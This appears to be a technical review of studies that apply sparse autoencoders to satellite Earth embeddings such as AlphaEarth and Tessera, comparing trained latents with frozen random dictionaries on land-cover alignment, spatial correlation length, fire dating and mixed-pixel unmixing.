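On AlphaEarth, the median raw dimension is aligned with 12 of the 20 groups and the median PCA component with 9. Of the Matryoshka SAE's 672 live latents (those that separate at least one class slightly better than chance), 80% are aligned with no group and only 8% with exactly one. The combined 88% aligned with at most one group is therefore weak evidence that the latents are specific, since most of them are aligned with none.

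The frozen decoder does just as well, with 89% of its latents aligned with at most one group. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. A latent that is active on a share p of a class and nowhere else scores 0.5 + p/2, so it must cover 30% of the class to reach 0.65. The average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. A latent that fired only on 10% of one class would be perfectly specific, but it would score 0.55 and count as aligned with nothing. A latent that fired on 10% of each of two unrelated classes would also count as aligned with nothing.

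The Matryoshka SAE's aligned latents look less specific than the frozen decoder's. Based on the percentages, about 80 of the Matryoshka SAE's 136 aligned latents match two or more groups, while the frozen decoder has a smaller share, about 107 of 234. Some of this overlap is real, since peat soils and wetlands, for instance, often occur together.

Trained SAEs do slightly better than the frozen decoder on other measures. At a looser cutoff of 0.60, a trained BatchTopK SAE had at least one matching latent for 140 of 159 map classes, compared with 129 for the frozen decoder. But the raw dimensions covered 151, and each figure comes from a single run. When the team picked the most specific match for each group, the raw dimensions also detected their groups better, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.75 for the latents. The SAE's selected latents were more specific, however, matching only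 their own groups.

### Spatial scale as a test

Biomes change over hundreds of kilometres, but roads and fields change within metres. Benson and colleagues therefore measured how quickly each latent's activation z varies across the land. For pixels h metres apart, they calculated the semivariance:

γ(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s′))²

where s and s′ are the two positions. Divided by the latent's overall variance, this rises towards 1 as the pixels become unrelated. The correlation length is the distance at which it reaches 0.63.

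On AlphaEarth, the median correlation length is 1,240 kilometres for raw dimensions, 200 to 270 for PCA, ICA and NMF components, and 20 to 33 for SAE latents. With a frozen decoder, the median is 23 kilometres, so the short correlation lengths also come from sparsity. A latent that is active in only part of the world cuts a broad gradient into pieces, and each piece varies over shorter distances than the whole.

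Six of the strongest latents in the Matryoshka SAE account for 40% of its squared activation, and they point roughly along the leading principal components. Because activations in these SAEs are mostly nonnegative, each of these latents seems to cover one end of a component, such as the boreal end. They mostly encode a pixel's location, so one concept may need separate latents on different continents.

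### Sub-types of forest and unfamiliar pixels

Benson and colleagues tried two applications, and consider neither reliable enough for practical use.

The researchers looked for latents that divide a coarse map class into finer types. Three latents for woody vegetation appeared to do so: one was most active in the wet tropics, another in dry savanna and the third in boreal and other conifer forest. But climate varies smoothly, so almost any compact division of the world's forests will resemble a climate map. In a broader test on all forest patches, the SAE's divisions didn't match maps of biomes and natural vegetation significantly better than random compact regions did. The frozen decoder also had latents at least as concentrated in each climate, although they covered less of each climate's area and showed less detail within patches.

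The other application was predicting where a model will fail. Suppose a model learns to estimate tree height from embeddings in one region and is then used elsewhere. Its errors should be larger on pixels far from the training pixels. The team measured this distance in both the raw embedding and the SAE's latents, giving more weight to dimensions that mattered for the prediction.

For tree height on AlphaEarth, distance in the latents ranked the errors better in 77 of 88 tests, and the median rank correlation rose by 0.17. For elevation, it ranked them better in only 41 of 88 tests, and the median didn't improve. An untrained random code with the same sparsity raised the tree-height correlation by 0.19, so the gain didn't come from the learned dictionary. On Tessera, the random code produced about a third of the SAE's gain.

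In an earlier version of the test, the SAE also seemed to help with elevation. That version used a separate prediction model for each kind of distance, and the model built on latents made larger errors, which were easier to rank. The advantage disappeared when both distances were used to rank the errors of the same model.

### Dated fires and locations

Unlike land-cover maps, records of fires and clearings include when the land changed. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) used such records to test SAEs, each trained on a single region. A latent for burned land should become active after a fire but not before. They selected groups of latents using some events and tested them on the rest. The groups correctly dated 85% of the remaining disturbances, and in every region they did better than random groups from the same dictionary.

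That comparison rules out lucky selection, but given the results of Benson and colleagues, it still seems possible that a dictionary of random directions would contain equally good groups. Screening a frozen random dictionary in the same way would test this.

Young and Keshav also removed the contribution of 32 burn latents from the embeddings of a Californian fire, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at finding burned land by 19 percentage points. Removing 32 random latents had almost no effect. When they retrained the SAE with other seeds, the burn group was more reproducible than its members. Individual atoms matched only loosely, with a median cosine of 0.63, while the group's average direction stayed nearly the same, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.96.

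Training on one region leaves more latents for local distinctions. In an Iowa scene, one latent was active on 40% of the pixels, and 91% of those were corn. It would easily pass the alignment test that most global latents fail.

Young and Keshav found that Tessera better recorded small fires whose scars healed quickly, while AlphaEarth better separated corn from soy. They suggest this is because the models treat time differently. The crop result may have a simpler explanation. Google lists the US Cropland Data Layer among the training targets of the current AlphaEarth version, and Young and Keshav use the same map to identify corn and soy. The map is weaker evidence of AlphaEarth's advantage if the model learned from it.

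*Earth Embeddings as Products* (2026) distinguishes location embeddings, which are computed from coordinates without an image as input, from pixel and patch embeddings. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three location-embedding networks, with only as many latents as the embedding had dimensions. Some latents responded to one kind of landscape in one region, such as Amazon rainforest, but another responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Activity confined to a compact area of the map is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents one concept.

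Betti and colleagues score a latent by how similar the places where it is most active look, and by how close together those places are. Benson and colleagues applied these scores to AlphaEarth. Relative to a latent that is equally active everywhere, the frozen decoder improved the scores by 69 to 87% as much as the trained SAEs did.

### Fractional cover in place of one class

None of the 76 references in the paper by Benson and colleagues is about unmixing. The paper's baselines include NMF, but without the sum-to-one constraint or a volume penalty. ICA is a poor model of mixed pixels because abundances aren't independent. A pixel with more water has less of everything else.

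Adding VCA to the baselines wouldn't be straightforward, because it looks for pure pixels at the corners of the data, and AlphaEarth's vectors lie on a sphere, where mixed pixels are corners too. Within one region, the vectors may point in roughly the same direction. If so, an analyst could rescale them onto a plane, as with unevenly lit spectra, and then look for corners.

An unmixing specialist would probably start by replacing the single-class labels with fractions. The maps assign each 10-metre pixel one class, although a 4-metre-wide road covers only 40% of a pixel it crosses. Some of the maps have 1-metre detail, but the team resampled them by taking the nearest value. For those maps, counting the 1-metre cells of each class inside each pixel would give the fractions.

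The problem grows with pixel size. For two other embeddings, OlmoEarth and MMEarth, each vector covers an area 80 metres wide, and the team labelled it with the most common class among 64 smaller pixels. If 36 of those pixels are water and 28 are forest, the label is water, even though 44% of the area is forest. The team skipped the alignment test for Copernicus-FM, whose cells are about 28 kilometres wide, because the most common land-cover class fills only 75% of a cell on average. An unmixing specialist would find these mixed cells the most interesting to test.

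With fractions as the reference, the test could check whether a latent's strength rises in proportion to cover. The current score depends only on rank, so it can't distinguish a latent that measures the amount of water from one that detects its presence. *A Composition-Aware Pretraining Framework for Geospatial Foundation Models* (Srinivas, 2026) trains a network to predict the fraction of a scene that belongs to each of several visual categories. These categories come from clustering, so they may not correspond to materials.

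Researchers could also make mixed pixels with known proportions. Averaging the embeddings of a water pixel and a forest pixel would test the SAE alone. If the two pixels activate different latents, describing the average embedding exactly would take about 32 latents, twice the usual number, so the SAE may drop the weaker ones.

Testing the embedding network requires mixing the satellite observations before they enter it. This is possible with Tessera, whose weights are public, but not with AlphaEarth, whose weights aren't. If the mixture's embedding lies on the line between the two pure embeddings, its position should give the proportions. Its distance from the line measures how nonlinear the embedding is.
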